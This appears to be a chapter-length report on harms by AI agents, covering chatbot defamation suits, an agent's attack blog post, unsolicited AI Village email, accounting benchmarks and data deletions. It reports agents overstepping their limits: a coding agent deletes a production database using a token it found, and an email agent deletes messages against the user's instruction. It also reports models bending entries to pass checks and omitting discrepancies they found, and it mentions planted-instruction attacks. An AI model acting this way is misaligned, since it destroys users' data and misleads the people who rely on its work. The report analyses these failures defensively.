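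OpenAI won the first of these suits to reach a judgment on the evidence. As Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age*, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit and sued OpenAI in June 2023. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. According to Adams, it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the statement, partly because of the disclaimers shown to him. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

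Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools. Some of the statements accused him of sexual assault and of having a criminal record, which he says the tools invented. Google replied that Starbuck had misused the tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone the statements misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

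Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The ruling does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google did not argue that the statements were true, and for this motion it assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Part of the dispute shows how little readers can tell from a text alone about whether it is true. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of routinely making things up. Adams replied that the admission could be accurate and left the matter to discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other.

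A second suit against Google is also proceeding. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing over AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that Google's AI generated a claim in 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained, and says Google privately apologised.

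Keene alleges that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026 with a prison location added. In September, he says, one summary called him a former drug-dealing "kingpin" and another said he had been sentenced for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He denies that he was a kingpin or ever faced a weapons charge. If his account is right, a filter for the original accusation would have missed the later ones. A reviewer would also have had to check each part of a statement separately, because one part could be true and another false.

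Complaints like Keene's matter in deciding fault. He and Starbuck both have to prove actual malice, and both argue that Google knew of the false statements because they had reported them. MJ Rathbun's operator says they learned of the attack only after it was published. If so, they had no such warning. It is uncertain how a court would treat an operator who had told the agent not to ask.

Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect AI companies. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it doesn't cover AI-generated content. But no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of late 2025, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Meta had settled a suit by Starbuck over chatbot defamation in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser.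 A Munich court has ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in AI Overviews, Security Management reports, and Google said it would appeal.

### Whether content harm depends only on the text

Li and Zhao count defamation as a content harm, which they write as h_c(out(a)), a function of the text that action a produces. They distinguish content harm from action harm, which arises when an action exceeds the authority the user granted or follows an instruction that an attacker planted.

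This division supports their case for checking actions outside the model. In an experiment they cite, a model trained to reject planted instructions still deleted a user account in 78% of attacks that lacked the usual warning words, though the version without that training refused.

MJ Rathbun's post fits the division less well. Li and Zhao argue that the same disinformation does equal harm whoever asked for it, and this seems right. The post could damage Shambaugh's reputation just as much whether or not the operator ordered it. They are also right that withholding the text would have prevented the harm.

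But the text alone doesn't determine whether a statement is disinformation. The agent's claim that Shambaugh hid the bots' comments reads the same whether or not he did, so h_c needs the state of the world, s, as a second argument, giving h_c(out(a), s). Training a model on texts labelled as harmful or harmless cannot supply s. The model is unlikely to know what a volunteer did on GitHub last week, though it may know a good deal about famous people from its training data.

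Content harm also depends on the action. If the agent had saved its post in the sandbox and never published it, out(a) would have contained the same words, but the post would not have harmed Shambaugh's reputation.

Li and Zhao propose judging agents by "action alignment", which requires that an action accomplish what the user intended, stay within the granted authority and be free of malicious or planted instructions. If the operator's account is true, the attack met the last two conditions, since the agent used only authority it had and nobody had told it to attack. Whether it met the first is debatable. The operator had asked for a blog about the agent's work and its dealings on GitHub, which describes the post fairly well, but the personality file also told the agent not to be an asshole. On a generous reading, the attack met all three conditions and so counts as an aligned action.

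If the operator did order the attack, the agent fails the test because it obeyed a malicious request. The harm to Shambaugh is the same whether or not the operator ordered it, so action alignment cannot measure harm to third parties. Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action as an open problem. Defamation by an agent lies on that boundary because it requires both a false statement and an act of publication, and the user may have permitted the publication.

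### Unwanted email from AI Village

An agent can also impose on strangers without saying anything false about them. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed what happened on Christmas Day 2025, when he found the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". One agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded furiously.

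Other programmers besides Pike received emails. AI Village wrote that its agents had taken the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", in a summary quoted in the It's FOSS article *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained. Gizmodo reported that Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, acknowledged to Willison that Pike had had a bad experience but defended the value of watching agents pursue open-ended goals.

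AI Village reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or hallucinations.

Permissions could have prevented much of this. A list of approved recipients would have stopped mail to strangers, and a daily limit would have reduced the volume. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, AI Village instead changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email, and admitted that it should probably have done so sooner. Unlike a recipient list, a prompt works only if the model complies. But a recipient list would also stop an agent from writing to a charity it has just discovered.

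Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces a message from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human, but they did not prevent it from emailing a stranger.

### Checking claims about people before publication

The suitable consequence review for posts like MJ Rathbun's checks claims about identifiable people before publication. The harness would hold the draft while a reviewer compared each factual claim with evidence. GitHub's records might show whether Shambaugh had hidden comments, and the pull request would show what reason he gave for closing it. The reviewer could cut the guesses about his feelings or leave them in as opinion.

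The reviewer would have to open the draft's sources, not just confirm that it cites some. Keene alleges that Google's AI cited Wikipedia for his supposed life sentence when the article contained no such claim. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented its sources.

Having a person review an agent's texts before they go out takes time that operators may not want to spend. MJ Rathbun's operator had set up the blog to avoid messages from the agent and told the agent to answer comments without asking. At five minutes each, checking AI Village's 300 emails would take a person 25 hours. Reviewing only texts that make claims about somebody's conduct would take much less time, because most reports of a bug fix could be published without review. A second model could do the first review, although automatic reviewers let some harmful actions through and stop some harmless ones.

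Human reviewers also miss errors. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh, it published quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site later retracted the article, and its reporter apologised. Asking Shambaugh to confirm the quotations would have exposed the error. When no public record can settle a claim, contacting the person it is about is often the best check, but this delays publication, and the person may not reply.

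A check for false claims would pass true facts arranged to mislead, as well as insults and the thank-you note to Pike. It would pass a person's real home address unless the reviewer also looked for private information. A review controlled by the operator wouldn't stop an attack the operator wanted, because they could approve the post or switch the review off.

In that case someone else, such as the site that hosts the blog, would have to do the checking. The host would also have to judge accusations made by its human users, unless it could tell which accounts belonged to agents. Shambaugh has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this.

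## Ledger entries that balance and are wrong

Every ledger entry has to balance, and software can reject any that doesn't, whereas a reviewer can only check the claims in a blog post by looking up the facts. But AI agents now do bookkeeping, and they can write entries that balance and are still wrong. TACIT's compiler would accept these entries too. The harm falls on people who rely on the accounts, such as a lender who judges a company by a profit it did not make.

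### One payment recorded three ways

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction in at least two accounts, as debits and credits with equal totals. A debit increases an asset or an expense, or reduces a debt. A credit reduces an asset, or increases a debt or income. When a company pays a supplier $100 that it owes, the bookkeeper debits accounts payable, the account for unpaid bills, and credits cash. Assets still equal liabilities plus equity, the owners' share. If the bookkeeper forgets one half of the entry, the totals differ, so the mistake can be detected. The totals still match if the bookkeeper records a payment that never happened or chooses the wrong account.

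*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models do accounting, gives the example of a manufacturer that keeps its books in dollars and owes a supplier £37,480.16. On 25 April 2025 a pound is worth $1.3234, so the company records a debt of 37,480.16 × 1.3234 = $49,601.24. It pays on 6 June, when the rate is 1.3720 and the same pounds cost $51,422.78. The difference of $1,821.54 is an exchange loss.

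An agent recording the payment should cancel the debt at its original value and record the rest as a loss. It could also leave out the loss, or add it to the cost of raw materials:

| | Correct entry | Missing loss | Misplaced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit accounts payable | $49,601.24 | $49,601.24 | $49,601.24 |
| Debit exchange loss | $1,821.54 | | |
| Debit raw materials | | | $1,821.54 |
| Credit cash | $51,422.78 | $49,601.24 | $51,422.78 |

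Debits equal credits in every column, but both wrong entries overstate profit by $1,821.54. Omitting the loss leaves the company's recorded cash higher than its bank balance. Misplacing the loss leaves cash correct but overstates the cost of the raw materials.

| Check | Correct entry | Missing loss | Misplaced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may write to the ledger file | Pass | Pass | Pass |
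| The format is valid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Debits equal credits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cash matches the bank statement | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The debt matches the supplier's statement | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The exchange loss is in the right account | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Telling the three entries apart takes information from outside them, such as the bank statement, or knowledge of how to account for currency.

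A finer permission could let the agent record supplier payments only in accounts payable, cash, and exchange gains or losses. This would block an entry that adds the exchange loss to raw materials. It would still allow an entry that omits the loss, because that entry uses only accounts payable and cash.

The example's answer key may contain a mistake that still balances. The invoice's two lines are for consulting and "foreign-currency support", but the key records the whole purchase as raw materials. A manufacturer would normally treat such services as an expense, unless they were part of the cost of making its stock. If the key is wrong, it overstates raw materials by $49,601.24, about 27 times the exchange loss. The key's answer still passes the double-entry check that Tumpati and colleagues apply to every answer.

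### How FinBalance tests models

Each FinBalance record contains a fictional business's invoices, bank statements, contracts and other paperwork for a month, a quarter or a year, along with irrelevant documents that look plausible. The model also receives the opening balances and a list of accounts. It has to write journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, and produce the closing balance sheet.

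People supplied the benchmark's accounting knowledge by writing the business scenarios, policies and document templates. A program combines these into records and calculates the answers. The main test has 480 ordinary records, spread over eight industries and five levels of difficulty, and another 230 whose documents contradict each other. In one, a customer's tax exemption certificate has expired but the invoice still charges no tax. When documents conflict, the model should report the contradiction using one of 23 codes and write no entries.

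Tumpati and colleagues score each ordinary record in two ways. They compare the balance sheet the model reports with the correct one. They also run the model's entries through their own ledger program and check whether the resulting balance sheet is correct.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet calculated from its entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
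| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

The last four models often wrote entries that added up to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. A program can fix that by adding up the entries, but it can't fix wrong entries, and even the best model's entries led to the wrong balance sheet in 45% of records. On records that involved foreign exchange, the balance sheet calculated from the entries was right 8% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 and 0% for the other four. Those records are also difficult in other ways, so currency may not be the main cause. Most of the six models now have successors, which probably score higher.

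Citations were less accurate than amounts. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citing lowered this rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Wrong citations matter because an accountant checking an entry starts with the documents it cites.

### What happened when models saw a failed check

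Tumpati and colleagues also tested whether a mechanical check could help models correct themselves. Their software calculated a balance sheet from the model's entries and compared it with the one the model reported. If the two disagreed, the model received the differences, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300, and had one chance to revise its answer. The feedback contained nothing about the correct answer or the documents.

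They ran this on a smaller set of 120 ordinary records and 23 contradictory ones. After one round of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 32.5 percentage points, a net gain of 39 records. Its rate of correctly identified contradictions fell by 13.0 points, or 3 records, which is not statistically significant. After a second round, the rate of correct balance sheets was 35.8 points above its original level, and the rate of identified contradictions was 21.7 points, or 5 records, below. That 21.7-point drop is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with only 23 records. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of identified contradictions fell by 52 points after one round.

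Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback leads the model to make the numbers agree when it should be questioning the documents. This would explain why a model that missed a contradiction did not find it on the second attempt. It explains the fall in the score less fully, because the models must also have missed some contradictions that they identified without feedback.

The experiment did not train the models or reward them for passing the check. Rewarding an agent for passing such a check would create a more serious problem. Let E be the agent's entries, L(E) the balance sheet a program calculates from them, and B the balance sheet the agent reports. The agent passes when B = L(E). This condition does not involve the documents, so an agent can meet it as easily with invented entries as with accurate ones, provided it adds them up correctly.

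Contradictory documents make this worse. The honest response is to stop and report the contradiction, but an agent that makes up a plausible figure to reconcile the documents can produce books that agree perfectly. Training on the check could favour that agent unless the developer also rewards correct reports of contradictions. FinBalance can supply such rewards because its program plants the contradictions, so their locations are known, whereas contradictions in a real company's books are not labelled.

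The check is still worth running because it repaired many balance sheets with little effort. A developer could limit the side effect by having the agent or a separate reviewer look for contradictions first, then running the check only on records that have none.

### Right amount, wrong account

Newer models seldom get the amount wrong, but they often choose the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 cryptocurrency transactions from the ledgers of seven organisations. Each model tried three times per transaction to write the entry that the organisation had recorded, for a total of 4,248 runs. The model used a different account from the recorded one in 2,328 runs (55%) and gave a wrong amount in 198 (5%). Some runs had both errors.

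In 2,141 of the 2,328 runs, the model's entry had the same number of lines as the organisation's. The usual mistake was therefore to substitute one account for another, which leaves the totals unchanged.

The task explains part of the difference between accounts and amounts, because the models received the value of each transaction but had to choose its account. Half the tasks offered 569 or more accounts. With 569, a two-line entry for a fixed amount can debit any account and credit any other, which gives 569 × 568 = 323,192 balanced entries. The right choice can depend on which legal entity owns a wallet or which trading strategy a payment belongs to, so two otherwise identical receipts of a stablecoin, a token pegged to the dollar, may belong in different accounts.

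The answer key is each organisation's own records, which Khattab and colleagues caution are not an independent audit. The organisations may have made mistakes, and another accountant might defend some of the models' choices. The 55% figure therefore measures disagreement with the organisations' books, and the share of entries that are wrong by any reasonable standard could be lower.

Khattab and colleagues also tested their scoring by replacing every amount in correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced. On 113 of the 118 tasks, they scored 0.85 or 0.90 out of 1, because amounts count for only 10% to 15% of the score. A company that accepted every entry scoring above 0.8 would have accepted these. The entries failed only one of the benchmark's seven required checks, the one that tests whether the important parts of the accounting are correct.

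A spreadsheet can also have valid formulas and totals that agree, yet still be wrong. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, some agents misread a pay schedule and, in their spreadsheets, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Among attempts with wrong final calculations by 12 Claude and GPT agents, misread instructions and poor professional judgement caused 85%, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%.

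Fixed rules catch many errors, but only the kinds their writers anticipated. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a year of tax and accounting records for each of 30 fictional Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. A rules engine caught 28 of the 30 errors that a program can detect mechanically, such as duplicate postings and unbalanced entries. It caught none of the errors that need judgement, such as private spending recorded as a business expense, because it had no rules for them. Theodoro and Theodoro point out that someone could in principle write those rules. An accountant could easily write one for exchange losses, but a rule for private spending would need to establish facts such as who ate the dinner on a receipt.

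### How reliably agents finish accounting work

Journal entries are one step in closing the books, the work of completing and checking a company's accounts at the end of each month. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 tasks from this work, set in ten fictional companies. The AI data company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. Agents had to find the relevant files themselves, and each task had an average of 13.7 criteria for a correct answer. Nine models attempted each task eight times.

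The benchmark's main score, Mean Criteria@3, is the average share of criteria met over three of the eight runs. Claude Fable 5 had the highest, 56.4%. Pass@8 is the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion in at least one of the eight runs, and Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest, 21.5%. Pass^8 is the share on which a model met every criterion in all eight runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, 2.6%. On 58% of the tasks, no model met every criterion in any run.

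Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, independently each time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and its chance of succeeding every time is p⁸. If p is 0.9, these chances are almost 100% and 43%. A company closes its books every month, so it needs the agent to succeed repeatedly, and at that rate the chance of twelve correct months in a row is 28%.

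These scores understate agents' performance on typical bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that three leading models had done badly on. They are also out of date. In December 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5% of criteria met, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark now has 100 tasks and averages four runs, so the rise from 56.4% is only a rough measure of progress. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

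Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models of July. They attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to reasoning and none to tool use. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The entry for such a release balances, and an agent that keeps the books may well have permission to make it. If the organisation then spends the money, it breaks its promise to the donor.

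Agents can also find an error and fail to act on it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model might identify a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. A reviewer who read only the agent's notes would think it had dealt with the problem.

Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a second harness based on Ramp's own. It gave each agent only the tools it needed, checked the arguments of every call and made the agents write changes one at a time. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5's gain was statistically significant. The tighter controls did little to make the accounting correct, though they may well prevent other kinds of harm.

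### The Clark-Wilson model

Computer scientists and accountants worked on this problem long before language models. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial computer security. Military rules at the time mostly controlled who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records, including fraud and error by staff who are authorized to use them. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held that October in response to their paper.

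Clark and Wilson treat the data in a business system as a model of something outside it, so an entry can agree with the rest of the ledger and still be wrong about the world. *Commercial Security*, a teaching page at the University of Cambridge, explains that staff can check the records by counting the actual stock or the company's money. The three main parts of Clark and Wilson's model deal with such mismatches in different ways.

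In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only through procedures that someone has certified to keep it valid, and the system lists which user may run which procedure on which data. Clark and Wilson give double-entry bookkeeping as an example of how such procedures keep records consistent.

In the currency example, the company could give the agent a procedure for paying foreign invoices and remove its permission to write entries freely. The agent would supply only the invoice number and the bank payment. The procedure would look up the original debt, subtract it from the payment and record the difference as an exchange loss. The agent could then neither omit the loss nor misplace it. This is the most that tighter permissions can do, and it works because the accounting decision is built into the procedure instead of left to the agent.

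It does not work for decisions that the procedure leaves to the agent. An agent could match the payment to the wrong invoice from the same supplier, and the procedure would then calculate the wrong exchange loss. When the invoice arrives, someone also has to decide whether the consulting is an expense or part of the cost of raw materials. The models in Crypto Accounting Bench mostly failed at choices of this kind. A company can write procedures for its common transactions, but an accountant or an agent would still have to choose between them.

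**Checks against the outside world.** Clark and Wilson also require regular tests that the data is valid, which for a business includes comparing the data with what it describes. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement exposes the missing loss, because the bank paid out $51,422.78 and the ledger has only $49,601.24. Neither the bank statement nor a count of the raw materials would expose the misplaced loss, because the cash and the quantity are correct and only the recorded cost of the materials is wrong. Someone would have to compare that cost with the supplier's invoice and the exchange rate on the day.

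Separation of duties requires that no one person control every step of a transaction. Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If different people do these steps, a clerk who invents an invoice needs help from others to get it paid. Whoever certifies a procedure should not be allowed to run it, or they could approve one that serves their own ends.

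A second person could catch either wrong entry in the currency example by comparing it with the exchange-rate notice and the payment advice, which states the loss of $1,821.54. They could also ask why consulting appears under raw materials. Their approval adds nothing if they only confirm that the entry balances, because the software has already checked that.

### Reconciling, approving and correcting entries

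Khattab and colleagues write that passing their benchmark "is not authorization to post autonomously to production books". They recommend keeping human review, reconciliation and a way to roll back entries. Reconciliation means comparing the ledger with another record of the same events and explaining every difference. It works well for cash because the bank keeps its own record, which the agent cannot change.

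Two records that depend on each other can agree and both be wrong. One APEX-Accounting task asks the agent to compare a law firm's list of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in its general ledger. Both had a balance of zero, and Muse Spark 1.1 reported that they reconciled. The firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as an expense, so the money was missing from both. The model had found the bills but did not open the document that settled how the firm should treat them. A reviewer should start from documents that came from neither the agent nor the ledger, in this case the lawyers' bills and the agreement with the client.

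The reviewer also needs to look for entries without a supporting document and documents without an entry. A reviewer who works only from the ledger would miss an invoice that the agent never recorded.

Many companies will want a second AI agent to act as the approver, because a person cannot read every entry. Suppose the first agent makes a certain mistake 10% of the time and the second overlooks it 10% of the time. The mistake gets through 1% of the time if the two fail independently, but 10% of the time if they fail on the same cases, which is as often as with no approver. Benchek and colleagues found models from different companies making the same mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 posted the same wrong cost variance, taken from the same source. Using a different model as the approver therefore doesn't ensure independence. It may help to give the approver the original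 documents and withhold the first agent's explanation.

False alarms also cost money. In an exploratory test on 60 fictional companies, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent to a strong set of fixed rules for finding errors. The agent found 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. Assuming each false alarm costs 250 Brazilian reais in professional time, the agent raised the cost for most companies. It lowered the average cost slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Running the rules first and having a person review only large or unusual entries would keep this cost down.

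Accountants normally correct a wrong entry by leaving it in place, adding a reversing entry that swaps its debits and credits, and then recording the transaction correctly. For the misplaced loss, the net effect is a debit of $1,821.54 to exchange losses and a credit of the same amount to raw materials. The ledger keeps both the mistake and its correction, which helps an auditor find other entries by the same agent. An agent should have permission to add reversing entries but not to edit or delete old ones.

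The further an error has spread, the less a correction can repair. The company would find the missing loss when it next compared its cash with the bank statement. If it does so monthly, that would be on 30 June, 24 days after the payment. The misplaced loss could go unnoticed until an auditor examined the value of the stock. If the financial year ended on 31 December, that would be at least 208 days after the payment. The auditor might not pursue the loss, because it is only 0.25% of the company's assets. If the company had by then used the materials and sold the products, the $1,821.54 would have moved into the cost of goods sold, and correcting raw materials would create a new error.

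Errors also accumulate between checks. If an agent makes n entries a day and a share q of them are wrong, it makes about nqT errors in T days. At 200 entries a day and an error rate of 1%, a company that checks every 30 days has about 60 errors to find, and one that checks once a year has about 730. The models in Crypto Accounting Bench could use the history of similar transactions to choose an account, which is sensible when that history is right. But an agent that relies on its own past entries in this way will repeat an early mistake, which will make it look like company policy.

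Reversing entries correct the ledger but don't undo what people did because of it. A company that paid too much tax on an overstated profit can usually reclaim the excess. If it paid the profit out to its owners, the money may be hard to recover, and a bank that relied on the accounts when it lent to the company still has the loan on its books.

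## Deletions made with valid credentials

In several incidents in 2026, agents reportedly deleted data that their users wanted to keep, using credentials such as tokens and passwords that the software accepted as valid. A deletion can be harder to correct than a wrong ledger entry because it can remove both the data and the means of restoring it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's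 systems.

The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, a request containing this instruction:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The volume held the production database, which customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

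On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

All of the deleted data was later recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company keeps off-site backups for every customer in case of disaster, and that the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable. The permanent harm was therefore the disrupted weekend and the work of rebuilding the bookings, which was much less than Crane feared when he wrote his account.

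### What the token allowed and what its owner believed

Press accounts differ on how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the agent as having permission to work with production-level access. Crane and Abdelwahab write that it found a token stored on the user's machine. If so, nobody gave the agent that token for this task, but it could read the file that held the token, and in Miller's terms this gave the agent the token's authority.

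According to Abdelwahab, the token was account-scoped, Railway's broadest kind, and gave access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his services. He says he got no warning that it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

The agent had been told to complete a task in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its rules prohibited guessing, and also prohibited running destructive commands in Git, the version-control software, unless the user asked. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the second rule did not literally apply, though its purpose was clear. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. It is easier to establish that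 the agent ran the command and that nobody had asked for a deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that workspace and project tokens existed and a project token could be limited to one environment. He concedes that the token-creation page did not make the right choice obvious.

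The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Custom domains usually belong to production, so a token for managing them might have needed production access. If that token could also delete volumes, confining it to one environment would not have saved the database, but allowing it only to change domains would have. He mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which lets users grant access to outside applications.

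### One command, two kinds of target

Deleting a volume is routine when it holds disposable test data, but it can put a company out of business when the volume holds the only copy of its bookings. The deletion request did not show whether customers depended on the volume or whether anyone could restore it.

Railway could include the environment in a permission check by looking up which one the identifier belongs to. Checking whether the customer has a working backup is harder, because the customer may keep copies with another company, and a copy may turn out not to work.

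An alleged deletion in September 2026 involved a similar confusion between a test copy and live data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim, made in a Reddit post that no longer exists, that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven such tasks went well.

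In the last task, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. While clearing the copy, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletions to a clean-up script the agent had written, which failed to recognise the links.

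These deletions would have passed a check of the path text alone, because each path began inside the test folder. CapScope's file tools would have resolved the links first, but its check on shell commands does not cover which files a script deletes. The operating system could have made the live folder read-only for the agent and any program it ran. If the developer's account is right, that would have prevented all of the loss without blocking any work the developer wanted.

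A third case appears not to have involved an agent. In October 2026, Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, relayed a claim by unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's programme director said a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

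### Permission to delete and approval to delete

An owner can know exactly what a credential allows and still want the agent to wait before using some of those permissions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting messages without approval.

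Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only that it attempted to delete emails.

She explains in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the main inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compressed the session when it grew too long and lost her instruction. She had also removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but was not sure whether she had missed one. If she is right about the compression, weeks of success on a smaller inbox could not have revealed the problem.

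The harness can check whether Yue has approved a deletion, which the mail service cannot do. It could give the agent read access only, show Yue the agent's list of proposed deletions, and delete exactly the messages she ticks. Compressing the conversation would not affect this rule, because it would be in the harness's code rather than the model's context. Yue could still approve a long list without noticing an important message in it.

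### How often agents exceed what users authorise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, tested this kind of failure on a larger scale in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The paper begins with an imagined case much like Yue's. Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it deletes some itself. The deleted emails are only promotions, so she loses nothing important, but the agent has still exceeded what she authorised.

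Each task in the benchmark AuthorizationBench has a contract (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of actions outside the user's authorisation. A run counts as a violation if the agent performs at least one action in O, regardless of whether it finishes the task or anyone is harmed. In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account violates the contract even if it finds the right fix.

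Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. They turned these cases into tasks and added variations, producing 286 tasks across ten areas, including healthcare, finance and travel. Each task contains some pressure to overstep. In 168 tasks the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient approved procedure. In the other 118 it is malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval.

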